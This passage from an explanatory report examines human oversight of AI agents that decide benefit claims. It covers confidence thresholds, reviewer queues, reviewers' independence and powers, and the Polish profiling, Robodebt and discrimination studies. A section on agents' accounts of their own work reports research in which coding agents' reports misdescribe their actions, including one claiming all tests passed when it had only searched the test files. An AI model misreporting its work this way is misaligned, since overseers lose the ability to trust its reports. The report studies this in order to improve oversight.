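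Reading all 1,000 claims at 86 seconds each is less safe than it looks. To correct 12 errors, the reviewers would need to catch only 24 per cent of the 50. But if they wrongly overrode 1 per cent of correct decisions, they would also spoil nine or ten, compared with less than one if they read only the selected 96. To leave the agency with as few wrong decisions as the selective review does, they would have to catch about 41 per cent of the errors.

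Reviewers also pay less attention as the number of requests grows. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models people approving the actions of AI coding agents and assumes that each request makes the reviewer a little less careful. In the model, sending the reviewer every action is less safe than sending a smaller share. Because this result comes from a model and not a study of real reviewers, it supports the idea that reviewing everything can reduce safety but gives no figure that an agency could adopt.

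### Confident errors

A confidence threshold works only if wrong decisions tend to come with low confidence. A system is well calibrated if its confidence matches its success rate, for example if it is right about 90 per cent of the time when it reports 90 per cent confidence. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) offers a reason why language models are often poorly calibrated. A model's stated confidence is generated text, and the model learns from its training text how people sound when they are sure, but not how often those people are right.

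*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 leading models on 200 multiple-choice questions and had them give a probability with each answer. The score was the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. Guessing among four options and stating 25 per cent each time would score 0.1875 on average. Five of the 15 models did worse. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367 and gave nearly every answer a confidence of either about 25 per cent or more than 80 per cent. The best models scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, so an agency can't assume that an accurate model's stated confidence is reliable.

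Agents that carry out long tasks are often far too confident. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had agents attempt 100 software tasks, then asked agents built on the same model how likely the finished work was to be correct. With Gemini 3 Pro, the average estimate was 77 per cent and the true success rate was 22 per cent. With GPT-5.2-Codex, the figures were 73 and 35 per cent. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) reports the same pattern for GPT-5.1 on five sets of tasks, with confidence exceeding the success rate by an average of 24 to 66 percentage points. Across five models, the average success rate also fell from 28.6 to 27.0 per cent as the researchers gave the agents more elaborate ways to track their uncertainty.

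Confidence figures can be even less reliable when they come from small models, which an agency might run on its own computers to protect claimants' data. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters gave near-maximum confidence more than 90 per cent of the time, whether or not they were right. If an agency sent a person only the claims that fell below a confidence threshold, few would be reviewed, and they might not be the ones the model got wrong.

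Developers can correct overconfidence by comparing stated confidence with results on past cases and fitting a curve that adjusts the confidence to match. In a study by Kaddour and colleagues, this reduced GPT-5.2-Codex's average gap between confidence and results from 42 percentage points to 1. However, the correction doesn't change how cases rank by confidence, and an agency that reviews its 96 least confident decisions selects them by that ranking alone. In randomly chosen pairs of one successful and one failed task from the study, the successful task had the higher estimate only 51 to 58 per cent of the time, depending on the model, when chance would give 50 per cent. With confidence figures that poor, the agency's 96 decisions would contain closer to 5 errors than 20.

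Software can also measure a model's confidence without asking the model for it, by generating several answers to the same question and counting how many agree. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, did this with 20 answers per question. On mathematics, agreement was a useful guide to accuracy. On medical exam questions, unanimous answers from two small models were right only 79 and 68 per cent of the time, and when answers were not unanimous, accuracy hardly varied with the level of agreement.

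These results come from quizzes and programming, and newer models have since replaced most of those tested, so an agency would have to measure its own system. Even a well-calibrated final agent can miss a mistake made earlier in the pipeline. If the intake agent records a dismissal as a resignation, the assessment agent can be rightly confident that someone who resigned without good cause gets no benefit. But it never read the employer's letter, so its confidence doesn't cover whether the person actually resigned.

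### When the caseload changes

A confidence threshold can stop working when the cases change. Suppose a large factory closes, and hundreds of workers send in a type of severance agreement that the agents misread. The agents remain as confident as before, but more of their confident decisions are wrong. Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, call this reliability drift and point out that repairing or retraining a model can take weeks, while the institution has to keep working.

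In one mathematical model, the best threshold for sending a case to a person depends on both the drift and the backlog. During drift, the institution should send people cases that it would normally automate. As the backlog grows, it should send them only the riskiest cases. These rules conflict when a drifting system produces more doubtful cases than the reviewers can handle. Beyond a certain combination of new cases and drift, no threshold can keep errors acceptably low without the queue growing endlessly. The institution then needs more reviewers, fewer cases or a better system.

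The agency might not even notice the drift. As Saketos and colleagues stress, a system that learns from its reviewers finds out whether a decision was right only if a person reviews it. If a few lucky results make one level of confidence look safe, the system stops sending such cases to people and never gets the evidence that would correct it. Their method assumes the lowest accuracy that the evidence so far allows, which keeps doubtful cases flowing to people until enough results are in. On the medical questions, a policy that took the confidence figures at face value incurred 20 to 65 times as much avoidable cost as the best version of their method. (They assume that the human expert is always right, which flatters any policy that relies on people.)

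More simply, the agency could reserve 10 of its 96 daily reviews for a random sample of the decisions that the threshold lets through. Reviewers would catch about one fewer error a day. In 20 working days, the sample would contain about seven errors that nobody would otherwise examine, and a sudden rise in that number would be a warning.

### Queues and limits on reviewers' workload

So far the agency's reviewers have read exactly 96 claims a day, but a fixed threshold selects a number that varies. It may select 70 claims on Monday and 120 on Tuesday, and any the reviewers can't reach have to wait.

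Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply a standard formula from queueing theory to this kind of work. The average wait is the product of three factors:

*ρ/(1−ρ) × variability × average time per case*

Here *ρ* is the share of the reviewers' capacity that incoming work takes up. The variability factor is 1 when review times vary as much as their average length, and smaller when they are more uniform. The agency's team finishes a review every 3.75 minutes on average, since four people each take 15 minutes. With a variability factor of 1, and treating the team as a single server as the formula does, the average waits are as follows:

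| Claims sent to reviewers per day | Share of capacity used | Average wait before review |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | 50% | 4 minutes |
| 80 | 83% | 19 minutes |
| 90 | 94% | 56 minutes |
| 95 | 99% | 5 hours 56 minutes |

Going from 90 to 95 claims a day adds about 6 per cent more work but makes the wait six times as long, because claims arrive irregularly. Reviewers can't save up free time from a quiet morning, but they do carry a busy morning's backlog into the afternoon. A team with spare capacity soon clears the backlog, while one that is almost fully occupied may need days. At 96 claims a day or more, the queue never settles at a steady length.

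Congestion also changes what is worth reviewing. Every minute spent on one claim delays all the claims behind it, so *c*, the cost of a review in the formula for a single case, rises with the queue. Bartolucci and Vivo calculate how a reviewer who takes this delay into account would behave. In one of their examples, the queue lengthens as risky drafts become more common, and the risk above which a draft is worth checking rises from 11 to 33 per cent. A draft with a 30 per cent chance of error, which would previously have been checked, now goes out unread. The reviewer in the model skips it to ration time, not out of laziness or inattention.

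*SARC* (2026), a proposed framework for governing AI agents, concludes that designers can't set the escalation rule separately from the number of reviewers. A review is useless if the expected wait is longer than the period in which the action can be reversed. If no reviewer is free in time, the framework treats the action as denied. This default is sensible when an agent tries to delete a database. It suits decisions on benefit claims less well, since blocking an award leaves the claimant without money and blocking a refusal leaves the claim undecided.

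Reid and colleagues propose that, before a queue builds up, an institution set a limit on the workload a reviewer can sustain for each level of risk and period of time. It would track how old the waiting cases are, how long reviewers spend on each case, and how many they approve per hour. It would also track the rates of escalation and override, and how often reviewers catch seeded errors (known wrong decisions placed among the real ones). When the load exceeds the limit, the institution would have to slow the system down, pause low-priority agents, or add reviewers.

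They give no figure for the limit, which is reasonable because cases differ so much, but this lets an institution short of staff set a high one. The agency's reviewers could each read at most 24 claims in a six-hour day. With a limit of 20 claims each, the team would read 80 a day and catch about two fewer errors, and the average wait would stay below 20 minutes.

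## Who reviews, and what power they have

The invented agency's selection rule sends up to 96 claims a day to its four reviewers. Suppose a reviewer notices that the intake agent has recorded a dismissal as a resignation. The claimant gets the money only if the reviewer has permission to change the decision and can do so without damaging their own career.

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for overseers but doesn't specify who they should be. Langer, Dachselt and colleagues write in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the report of a 2025 research seminar, that the overseer can be an employee who uses the system at work or an outside party.

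### Five candidates for the role

Several parties gain when claims are processed quickly. A manager may have to answer for the backlog, a supplier may earn a fee for each claim, and a finance ministry may already have budgeted for the savings. A reviewer's independence from them depends on who sets the reviewer's targets, writes the appraisal and can end the contract.

| Candidate | Competence needed | Independence from those who gain from speed |
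|---|---|---|
| Caseworker | Eligibility rules, local employers, how to read a claim file | Low, since the manager who must clear the backlog usually writes the appraisal |
| Domain expert, such as an employment lawyer or a doctor | Deep knowledge of one kind of question | Medium, since professional standards offer some protection but the institution pays |
| Dedicated AI overseer | How the agents work and fail, how to read their logs | Low inside the team that runs the pipeline, higher outside it |
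| Compliance officer | Data protection and benefits law, contracts, audit methods | Fairly high with a direct line to the head of the agency |
| Outside body, such as an ombudsman or state auditor | Law and investigation, and enough technical knowledge to question the agency's account | High, although it needs the agency's co-operation to see anything |

More independent reviewers tend to know less about the individual case. A caseworker may know that a certain employer calls every dismissal a resignation, but has to keep working with the manager after the review. An ombudsman, who has nothing to fear from the manager, may never have heard of the employer.

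Experts have a narrower weakness. A doctor can tell whether a back injury rules out warehouse work, but may not suspect that the agents left a page out of the medical file. A dedicated overseer would suspect the omission but couldn't judge the injury. The overseer also has a conflict of interest if they work for the digital department and it reports its success as the share of claims that need no human work.

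Compliance officers are better placed to resist pressure for speed, but they have their own interest in showing that the agency followed its procedures. A log showing that someone reviewed every selected claim may satisfy them even if the reviews caught nothing.

Outside reviewers depend on the institution for access, and they lose much of the advantage of being outside it if they may not publish what they find. When the Royal Statistical Society offered to help review Ofqual's exam-grading algorithm, Ofqual responded with non-disclosure agreements and limited engagement, according to the EDPS.

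No reviewer is good at everything, so an agency has to divide the work, much as Gaube and colleagues describe in their three levels of oversight. They also suggest that a domain expert take the borderline cases and that a compliance officer check whether the operators and developers talk to each other. The institution has to assign these tasks explicitly, because oversight does not happen by itself when several people each have a partial view.

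The legal paper *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* calls for criteria covering both the knowledge and the moral character of the people who intervene. An agency can test knowledge with an exam, but character is much harder to test, and the agency would probably do better to watch for patterns in what its reviewers change.

In the invented agency, all four reviewers are caseworkers who report to the head of claims, who has a target of 1,000 decisions a day. This arrangement is the cheapest and the least independent. Moving the four to the legal department would cost almost nothing, and they would keep their knowledge of claims, though it might fade after a few years away from casework.

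### Six powers, from comment to suspension

A reviewer's job title is a poor guide to what they can do. The possible powers can be ranked from weakest to strongest, and each stronger power requires more from the software and the staff rules.

The weakest power a reviewer can have is the power to comment. The reviewer records a doubt, but the decision still goes out. This requires one text field and a rule naming who must read and answer the comments. *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2025) reserves the term "human intervention" for people with the competence and authority to potentially change an output. By that definition, a reviewer who can only comment does not intervene.

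A reviewer with the power to return a case can pause the decision. The pipeline must then hold the letter and the payment. It must also accept instructions such as "read page two of the employer's letter", because without new instructions or documents the same agents may well repeat their answer. The staff rules need to count a returned case as finished work so that returns don't lower the reviewer's daily total. They also need to set a deadline for returned cases, since the claimant isn't paid in the meantime.

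An override replaces the decision. The reviewer needs permission to write to the agency's records and must correct the underlying fact as well as the result. If a reviewer changes "refused" to "awarded" but leaves "resigned" in the file, the next agent that opens the file may stop the benefit again. The main danger in the staff rules is that they can make disagreeing with a decision more work than agreeing with it. If agreeing takes one click but disagreeing takes a written justification and a supervisor's signature, reviewers have an incentive to agree. An agency can reduce the difference by asking for a short reason in both cases.

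Halting an agent stops its unfinished work, on one claim or on all of them. Telling the language model to stop is not enough, because it may already have requested a payment. The stop has to be built into the ordinary software that passes the model's requests to the tools, and this software must also define what the other agents do while one is halted. A reviewer should be able to halt an agent first and explain afterwards. If permission takes an hour, an agent that handles a claim every few seconds will have finished hundreds by then. Few employees will halt an agent if a false alarm raised in good faith counts against them.

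Rolling back reverses what an agent has already done. Suppose the agents have misread the severance agreement of a closed factory for three weeks and wrongly refused 200 claims. The agency needs a log of which documents were used in each decision to find those claims, and the earlier state of each record to restore them. Its staff rules must specify who contacts the claimants and whose budget pays the arrears. Rolling back a wrong award is harder to justify than rolling back a wrong refusal, because it takes money from someone who may have relied on it. It also amounts to a new decision, which deserves its own review.

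The strongest power is to suspend the whole system and return to manual work. This is technically the simplest power to use, since almost any system can be switched off, but the organisation may be unable to cope without the system. At 96 careful decisions a day, the agency would have 4,520 people waiting after a working week. It would also need staff who can still decide a claim unaided, a skill that fades without practice. A realistic plan therefore includes a reserve of trained staff, or a simple interim rule such as continuing existing benefits until the system is running again.

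The person whose targets would suffer from a suspension should not decide whether to suspend the system. The agency could instead set a trigger in advance. If reviewers found 15 errors in the monthly random sample instead of the usual seven or so, the compliance officer would have to suspend the system or explain in writing why not.

Most reviewers need only the powers up to override, provided they can quickly reach someone with more. A caseworker who overrides the tenth wrong refusal from the same factory has helped ten people, but the agents are still refusing the eleventh. Someone has to collect these cases and pass them to a person who can halt the agent. (An agency can give some of these powers to a checking agent, which raises problems of its own.)

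### Poland: a right that clerks seldom used

Reviewers can lose a power without any change in the written rules. A well-documented case is Poland's job centres, which used a scoring system from 2014 to 2019 to sort unemployed people into three groups. The system used a fixed scoring rule rather than AI agents, but the clerks were in much the same position as the invented agency's reviewers.

AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that the score used 24 pieces of data. Eight came from registration, including age, gender, disability and length of unemployment. A clerk collected the other 16 in an interview. The questions sounded open, but the clerk had to pick each answer from a list. The list for the main obstacle to finding work had 22 options.

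The software then assigned each person one of three profiles, which determined the help they could apply for. Between 2 and 5 per cent of people got the first profile, for those likely to find work quickly. About two thirds got the second and received most of the resources. Around 30 per cent got the third, for people with serious difficulties such as chronic illness or addiction, and local centres offered them little.

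Officially, the profile was advice. The clerk saw it and could accept or refuse it. In early statistics, clerks overrode the result in just under 1 in 100 cases. Most lacked the time to consider decisions in detail, and they feared repercussions from their supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. The EDPS describes the same fear more generally, as reluctance to override a system that may turn out to be right.

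The low override rate is unlikely to mean that the system made few mistakes. In the government's own evaluation, 44 per cent of job centres called the profiling useless in their daily work, and 80 per cent wanted it changed. Nobody knows the true error rate, but if it had been 5 per cent, as in the invented agency, clerks who changed 1 per cent of the results could have corrected at most a fifth of the errors.

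The figure may also understate clerks' influence. A clerk who disliked the likely result could have picked a different option from the list during the interview, and the system would have recorded no override. AlgorithmWatch reports that some offices adjusted decisions to meet the unemployed person's expectations, while in many others the computer's decision was final. All the offices worked under the same law and used the same software, so the differences must have come largely from the offices themselves.

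*How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025) draws on the Polish case to argue that research on oversight has focused too much on the limits of human thinking. It identifies four groups of factors that shape what frontline staff can do: policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. Training on automation bias would have done little to help the Polish clerks, who needed more time per case and a supervisor who would defend a reasonable override.

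Outside bodies ended the scheme. The Supreme Audit Office found the profiling ineffective and potentially discriminatory, since single mothers, people with disabilities and rural residents were more likely to be placed in the third group. The Human Rights Commissioner took the case to the Constitutional Court on the formal ground that parliament should have specified in law which data the tool could use. The court agreed in 2018, and the government decided to abolish the system by December 2019. A clerk could have corrected an individual profile faster than any of these bodies, but they could act against the system as a whole.

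### Robodebt: targets for volume

Australia's Robodebt scheme put staff under more direct pressure. It ran from July 2015 to November 2019, according to APSC's *Part A*, an account by the commission that oversees the country's public service. It began as a manual programme and continued in several online versions. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's banking regulator, explains that the scheme aimed to recover overpaid benefits going back to the 2010–11 financial year and relied heavily on "income averaging".

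Averaging spreads a person's yearly income evenly over the year. Suppose someone earned 26,000 Australian dollars between July and December, lost the job, and lived on benefits from January to June. Averaging assigns 1,000 dollars to each of the 26 fortnights, including the 13 in which the person earned nothing. The person then appears to have had unreported income while on benefits and gets a demand for repayment. Anyone with the payslips could quickly see that the person earned all the money before going on benefits.

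A compliance officer named Simpson told the Royal Commission, the public inquiry into the scheme, that he and his colleagues noticed early on that the calculations rested on invalid assumptions. Managers told them it was not their role to question policy. Simpson also described an office spreadsheet that ranked officers by the number of calls they made and debts they raised, so an officer who spent an afternoon establishing that someone owed nothing would have dropped in the ranking.

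Karen Harfield, then the general manager responsible for customer compliance, had learned by about September 2016 that the department was applying averaging to more people than it had intended. She told the inquiry that senior staff resisted an overhaul because the government's budget targets required more interventions (The New Daily, *Top staff resistant to robodebt overhaul*, 2022). Stopping to check would have left a budget shortfall.

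Some officials had raised doubts before the scheme existed. Macdonald (2023), in *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*, recounts that in 2014 an assistant director, Tenille Collins, was uneasy that nobody had tested the proposal with policy, legal or outside experts. Her director shared her reservations but felt pressure to move the proposal forward quickly. Other public servants told the inquiry that they felt silenced, and some left the service.

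On the scale of powers, these employees could only comment, and their managers discouraged even that. Robodebt is therefore much better evidence about incentives than about how well people detect a computer's errors, because detection was not the problem. If the invented agency ranked its reviewers by claims closed per day, a reviewer who took 25 minutes to reconstruct a misread employment history would look worse than one who approved four claims in the same time.

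The Robodebt Royal Commission's *Report* (2023) recommends moving one small decision from software to staff. The benefits agency marks the files of vulnerable people, and the commission wanted it to remove any feature that lets these marks expire automatically. Staff would have to contact the person before removing a mark. The commission also asked politicians to abandon the narrative of taxpayer versus welfare recipient, which changes to the software reviewers use could not achieve.

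### Blame without control

A reviewer with little power can still carry much of the responsibility. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares human operators to a car's crumple zone, the part that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. She argues that when a highly automated system fails, the nearest human operator can absorb the moral and legal blame for the whole system, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

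Elish draws on the accidents at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and on Air France flight 447 in 2009. At Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open, but operators believed it had closed because of a control panel light that showed only that the system had sent the command to close it. On flight 447, the autopilot switched itself off over the Atlantic when ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in conditions they had rarely practised. Public accounts of both accidents put much of the blame on human error, although the design had given people misleading information or handed them control at a difficult moment.

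A benefits reviewer can end up in the same position less visibly. The reviewer confirms a refusal in 86 seconds, based on a consistent summary, and the agency's log records a name and a time. If the claimant later loses their home, the log shows that a human made the decision, but not that the day's quota left no time to open the employer's letter, which was three clicks away.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Green argues that people mostly cannot do what oversight policies require of them, so the policies lend legitimacy to flawed algorithms and let agencies and vendors avoid accountability. Green would require an agency to justify its use of an algorithm, and show evidence that the proposed oversight works, before using the algorithm.

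Elish's argument rests on a few well-chosen accidents, which show that misplaced blame can happen but not how often. Operators also make real mistakes, and reviewers who have the documents and enough time to read them deserve some of the blame if they don't.

Robodebt doesn't fit the pattern well either. In March 2026 Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that two of the six people referred to it over the scheme, both senior officials, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One of them, Mark Withnell, had intentionally misled officers of another department in 2015 while they prepared the proposal for a cabinet committee (NACC, 2026). The commission cleared the other four of corrupt conduct. But these findings took a royal commission and more than ten years from the scheme's beginnings, and few wrong decisions receive that kind of scrutiny.

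An agency could make it easier to assign blame fairly by logging, for each review, which documents the reviewer opened, how many claims were waiting, and which powers the reviewer had at the time. An investigator could then see whether a wrong refusal came from a careless reviewer or from a manager who had allowed 86 seconds for the review.

### The European experiment on hiring and lending

Even reviewers with enough power and no quota bring their own preferences to the work. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested the effects of this in one of the largest experiments on the subject, published as *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025).

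The researchers first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany as "applicants". As a stand-in for job performance, each applicant added up as many sets of four numbers as possible in five minutes. As a stand-in for repaying a bank, each received a loan of 100 units of play money, which grew to 300, and decided how much to give back. The team used the results to train two kinds of AI system. The "generic" one used all available characteristics, including gender and nationality, and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The "fair" one did not use gender or nationality.

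In the summer of 2023, 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking then chose among the applicants. Each saw 12 pairs and picked one person from each pair to hire or lend to. Their pay depended on how well an applicant they had chosen had done. The researchers assigned 460 of them to decide alone, 474 to see the fair system's grades and 477 to see the generic system's grades. They told the last two groups which system's grades they would see, and warned the generic group that relying on that system might lead them to discriminate. Beforehand, participants had stated which kinds of applicant they preferred.

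The professionals made little use of the advice. Even when the AI rated one applicant far above the other, they chose the better-rated one only about 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. They followed the fair system no more often than the generic one. What they said about their reliance on the system had no detectable relation to what they did, although such groups often describe themselves in interviews and questionnaires as careful users of AI. They also rated both systems as equally fair, even though the researchers had told them about the difference.

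Bankers with the generic system lost money by ignoring its advice. The applicants they picked repaid 110 units on average, but following every recommendation would have brought 120. Without AI, the professionals in both fields did no better than chance.

The team measured discrimination by estimating how much an applicant's gender or nationality changed the chance of selection when other characteristics were equal. Without AI, participants favoured women and Germans. The fair system removed the advantage for women, but German participants kept their bias against Italians. Italians were at a greater disadvantage with the generic system.

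The published accounts differ on how the generic system affected women. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, the team's conference paper, reports that the bias against men turned into a bias against women. The detailed analysis in the longer report finds that the bias against men shrank overall and reversed among male participants. In both, the system shifted choices towards men, and the human in the loop did not prevent it.

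Gaudeul and colleagues found no sign that prejudiced people used a fair system as a neutral baseline to discriminate more precisely, although they had also suspected this might happen. Participants' stated preferences affected their choices about equally with either system or with none.

Company interests came up in the one-hour interviews that followed with thirteen volunteers. Participants saw themselves as representing their employer and showed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. Some would have accepted a discriminatory recommendation if it matched the company's strategy. "A bank is there to make money, not to help people," one said. Participants also asked for clearer guidance on when to override.

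The report concludes from this that participants put their company's interests before fairness. That is plausible, but the evidence is narrow. The interviews covered 13 volunteers, and the researchers deliberately did not report how many people expressed each view. The experiment did not set an employer's interests against fairness, so it cannot show how much fairness people would give up. But the interviews do fit the evidence from Poland and Australia, where staff also followed their organisation when it conflicted with their own judgement.

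The experiment is less useful for estimating the benefits agency's catch rate. Participants stated a preference between two strangers based on six characteristics and had no documents that could prove the system wrong, whereas a reviewer with an employer's letter can check the facts. The experiment is more relevant to judgements such as whether a claimant's reason for resigning was good enough. The agency should expect a reviewer's sympathies to influence those judgements even if the agents are fair.

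Such influence isn't inevitable. In *Human-AI Interactions in Public-Sector Decision Making* (2021), Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested 1,345 civil servants for "selective adherence", the habit of following an algorithm mainly when it confirms a stereotype, and found none. The test took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results. The researchers suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to bias. If they are right, an agency might keep some of that alertness by showing reviewers past cases of discrimination, although the effect might fade as officials forget the scandal.

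### Judges and child-welfare screeners

Two older bodies of field evidence seem to conflict on whether people should be free to override a score. Both concern simple statistical tools that predate AI agents, but unlike the experiments, they involve real decisions by experienced professionals.

The evidence against discretion comes from American courts. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac, in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2019), studied judges in Virginia who received a score for a defendant's risk of reoffending before sentencing. The scores led judges to give longer sentences to defendants with high scores and shorter sentences to those with low scores. But Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and over time the judges appeared to use the scores less.

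Part of the explanation was age. Young people reoffend more often, so the tool gave them high scores, but judges systematically treated them leniently. These overrides meant that an older defendant could expect a harsher sentence than a younger one with the same score. Overrides also differed by race in Kentucky, where the law recommended release without money bail for people with low or moderate risk scores. Alex Albright found in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019) that judges overrode this recommendation more often for black defendants than for white defendants with similar moderate scores.

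The evidence for discretion comes from a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. When someone reports that a child may be in danger, a call screener decides whether to send an investigator. Since 2016 the screener has also seen a score from 1 to 20 that estimates the child's risk of later removal from home. For some time a technical fault fed wrong data into the tool, so some scores were too high or too low. This let researchers compare what screeners did with correct and incorrect scores.

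Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) that screeners followed the tool less often when its score was wrong, even where an override needed a supervisor's approval. Nobody had told the screeners about the fault, but they had evidently noticed something in these cases.

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) analysed four years of decisions at the same hotline. The gap between the shares of black and white children selected for investigation was 9 percentage points with the screeners' decisions, and would have been 20 if the algorithm had decided alone. The screeners' effect on accuracy was less clear, so the smaller gap did not necessarily mean that children were better protected.

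The findings seem contradictory mostly because the people were overriding different things. In Allegheny, the tool was not scoring families as designed, and the screeners could notice because they had heard the caller and could look up the family's records. A low score for a family with a long history of reports would have looked odd. In Virginia, the scores were working as intended. The judges disagreed with them because a sentence also has to reflect how much blame a person deserves, and judges traditionally hold young people less responsible. More accurate scores would not have settled that disagreement.

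The studies also used different measures of success. De-Arteaga and colleagues asked whether people resisted wrong scores, which is close to a catch rate. Stevenson and Doleac asked whether sentencing with the tool reduced crime, a goal the judges only partly shared. By that measure, leniency towards a 19-year-old counts as a failure in using the tool, even if the judge would defend it as just.

The racial gap shrank in Pennsylvania, but in Kentucky overrides put black defendants at a disadvantage. These findings don't support a general rule that people make automated decisions better or worse. Whether human review helps or harms depends on the bias in the tool and the bias of the people who correct it, so an agency has to measure both.

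For the benefits agency, the most useful way to sort overrides is by reason. A reviewer who changes "resigned" to "dismissed" after reading the employer's letter is correcting a fact, as the Allegheny screeners did. A reviewer who awards the benefit because the waiting period seems too harsh on young parents is changing the policy for one claimant, and a different reviewer may not do the same for the next young parent. The agency could ask reviewers to give one of three reasons for each override: a wrong fact, a wrongly applied rule, or an unfair rule. Reviewers would correct facts and misapplied rules immediately. Complaints that a rule is unfair would go to the people who can change it for everyone, with a deadline to respond.

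## What the reviewer is shown

Reviewers who can override a refusal still need a reason to do so. If they see only the agents' conclusion and a fluent summary, a wrong refusal can look exactly like a right one, and even a careful reviewer with plenty of time may approve it.

### One misread payslip

The invented agency lets people who work a few hours a week keep their unemployment benefit if they earn less than €600 a month. A claimant sends in her June payslip, which lists €480 in gross pay for the month and, in a box further down, a year-to-date total of €2,880. The intake agent enters €2,880 as her monthly earnings.

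The later agents make no mistakes of their own. The assessment agent compares €2,880 with the €600 limit and refuses the claim. The checking agent confirms that the comparison is correct. The final agent drafts a letter telling the claimant that she earns too much, and writes a summary for the reviewer with a stated confidence of 97 per cent.

By now the figure appears in the assessment, the check, the letter and the summary. All four copies come from the first agent's single reading of the payslip, which no later agent opened, so the figure looks better supported than it is. Rereading the summary won't reveal the error, because the summary is consistent throughout, but the reviewer would find it in seconds by looking at the payslip.

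### What each item can reveal

| What the reviewer may see | Errors it can reveal | What it shows in the payslip case |
|---|---|---|
| Source documents | Misread, overlooked or invented facts | €480 for June |
| Recommendation | Results that conflict with what the reviewer already knows | A refusal, which seems plausible |
| Confidence figure | Cases that the system found doubtful | 97 per cent |
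| Explanation | Gaps and contradictions in the reasoning | Sound reasoning from a wrong figure |
| Agents' messages | The step at which a fact changed or disappeared | The figure first appears in the intake agent's output |
| Rule applied | An outdated or misapplied rule | The correct €600 limit |
| Similar past cases | Unusual values and unequal treatment | Other part-time staff at the same firm earn about €500 |

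Only the source documents prove that the €2,880 is wrong. The past cases make it look odd, and the messages show where it came from. The reviewer also needs the rule, since someone with only the payslip would miss an outdated earnings limit. They need the whole file too, because an agent that overlooks a page won't cite it. Past cases can mislead the reviewer. If the agents have misread every payslip from this employer, the earlier decisions will match the new mistake.

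The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) recommends giving people who oversee automated decisions a confidence score and a clear rationale. The agency's reviewer has both, but they support a refusal that is wrong.

### Agents' accounts of their own work

An agent's account of a decision can mislead by misdescribing what the agent did, or by accurately describing reasoning that started from a wrong fact, as in the payslip case. Making the agents perfectly truthful about their reasoning would not have prevented the mistaken refusal in that case.

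Misdescription is also common, at least among agents that write software. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared agents' final reports with logs of their actions, such as reading a file or running a command, in 5,851 real programming sessions. The software around the agent records the log automatically, whereas the language model writes the report.

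A typical session had 59 actions, and the agent's report made four claims about them. On average, the reports referred to about one action in eleven. A second language model read only the report, tried to work out which types of action the agent had taken, and scored 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. More worryingly, the further an agent departed from its original plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of the work.

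Some reports also described results that the agent had done nothing to produce. One agent said that all tests had passed when it had only searched the text of the test files. A human checker found support in the logs for only 36 of 99 claims. That sample excluded claims that simple matching rules could settle, so it probably makes the reports look worse than they are overall. All the sessions involved programming, and an agent that processes a benefit claim in five steps might leave out much less. But a reviewer can't rely on a poor report to signal a problem with the work, because reports from sessions in which developers later changed the agent's code were only about 1.6 percentage points less complete than the rest.

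An agent's reasoning trace, the working notes it writes before answering, is somewhat better evidence than its final report. Reid and colleagues note that the trace may not match the strategy a model follows, but they still consider it one of the best tools available because the model uses these notes to work through the task. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi are more pessimistic in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), citing research on agents whose reports conceal failures.

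The agent's account is most useful to a reviewer as a list of claims to check. For example, "Monthly earnings of €2,880, according to the June payslip" helps if the reviewer then looks at the payslip.

### Experiments with recommendations and explanations

Designers often add an explanation, hoping it will help people tell good recommendations from bad ones. In experiments, explanations have often made both more persuasive, or have failed to help people spot the bad ones.

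In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (2021), Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues ran one such test before today's language models existed. They asked 220 American clinicians, most of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for invented patients, and scored the choices from 0 to 1 against the ratings of five experts. Clinicians who decided alone averaged 0.357. Correct recommendations did not significantly improve the score, but wrong ones lowered it to 0.299.

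The lowest score, 0.262, came when a wrong recommendation appeared with a simple explanation listing four aspects of the patient's history. Wrong recommendations without any explanation scored 0.298, so the recommendation itself caused most of the drop. But the short, easily understood list of reasons did not help the clinicians avoid the error.

A more recent experiment involved people whose work is closer to that of the agency's reviewers. For *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) recruited 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles who help people apply for food benefits. The caseworkers answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions, and the researchers asked them not to look anything up. Those who worked alone got 49 per cent right, compared with 76 per cent for those who saw suggestions from a simulated chatbot that was at least 96 per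 cent accurate.

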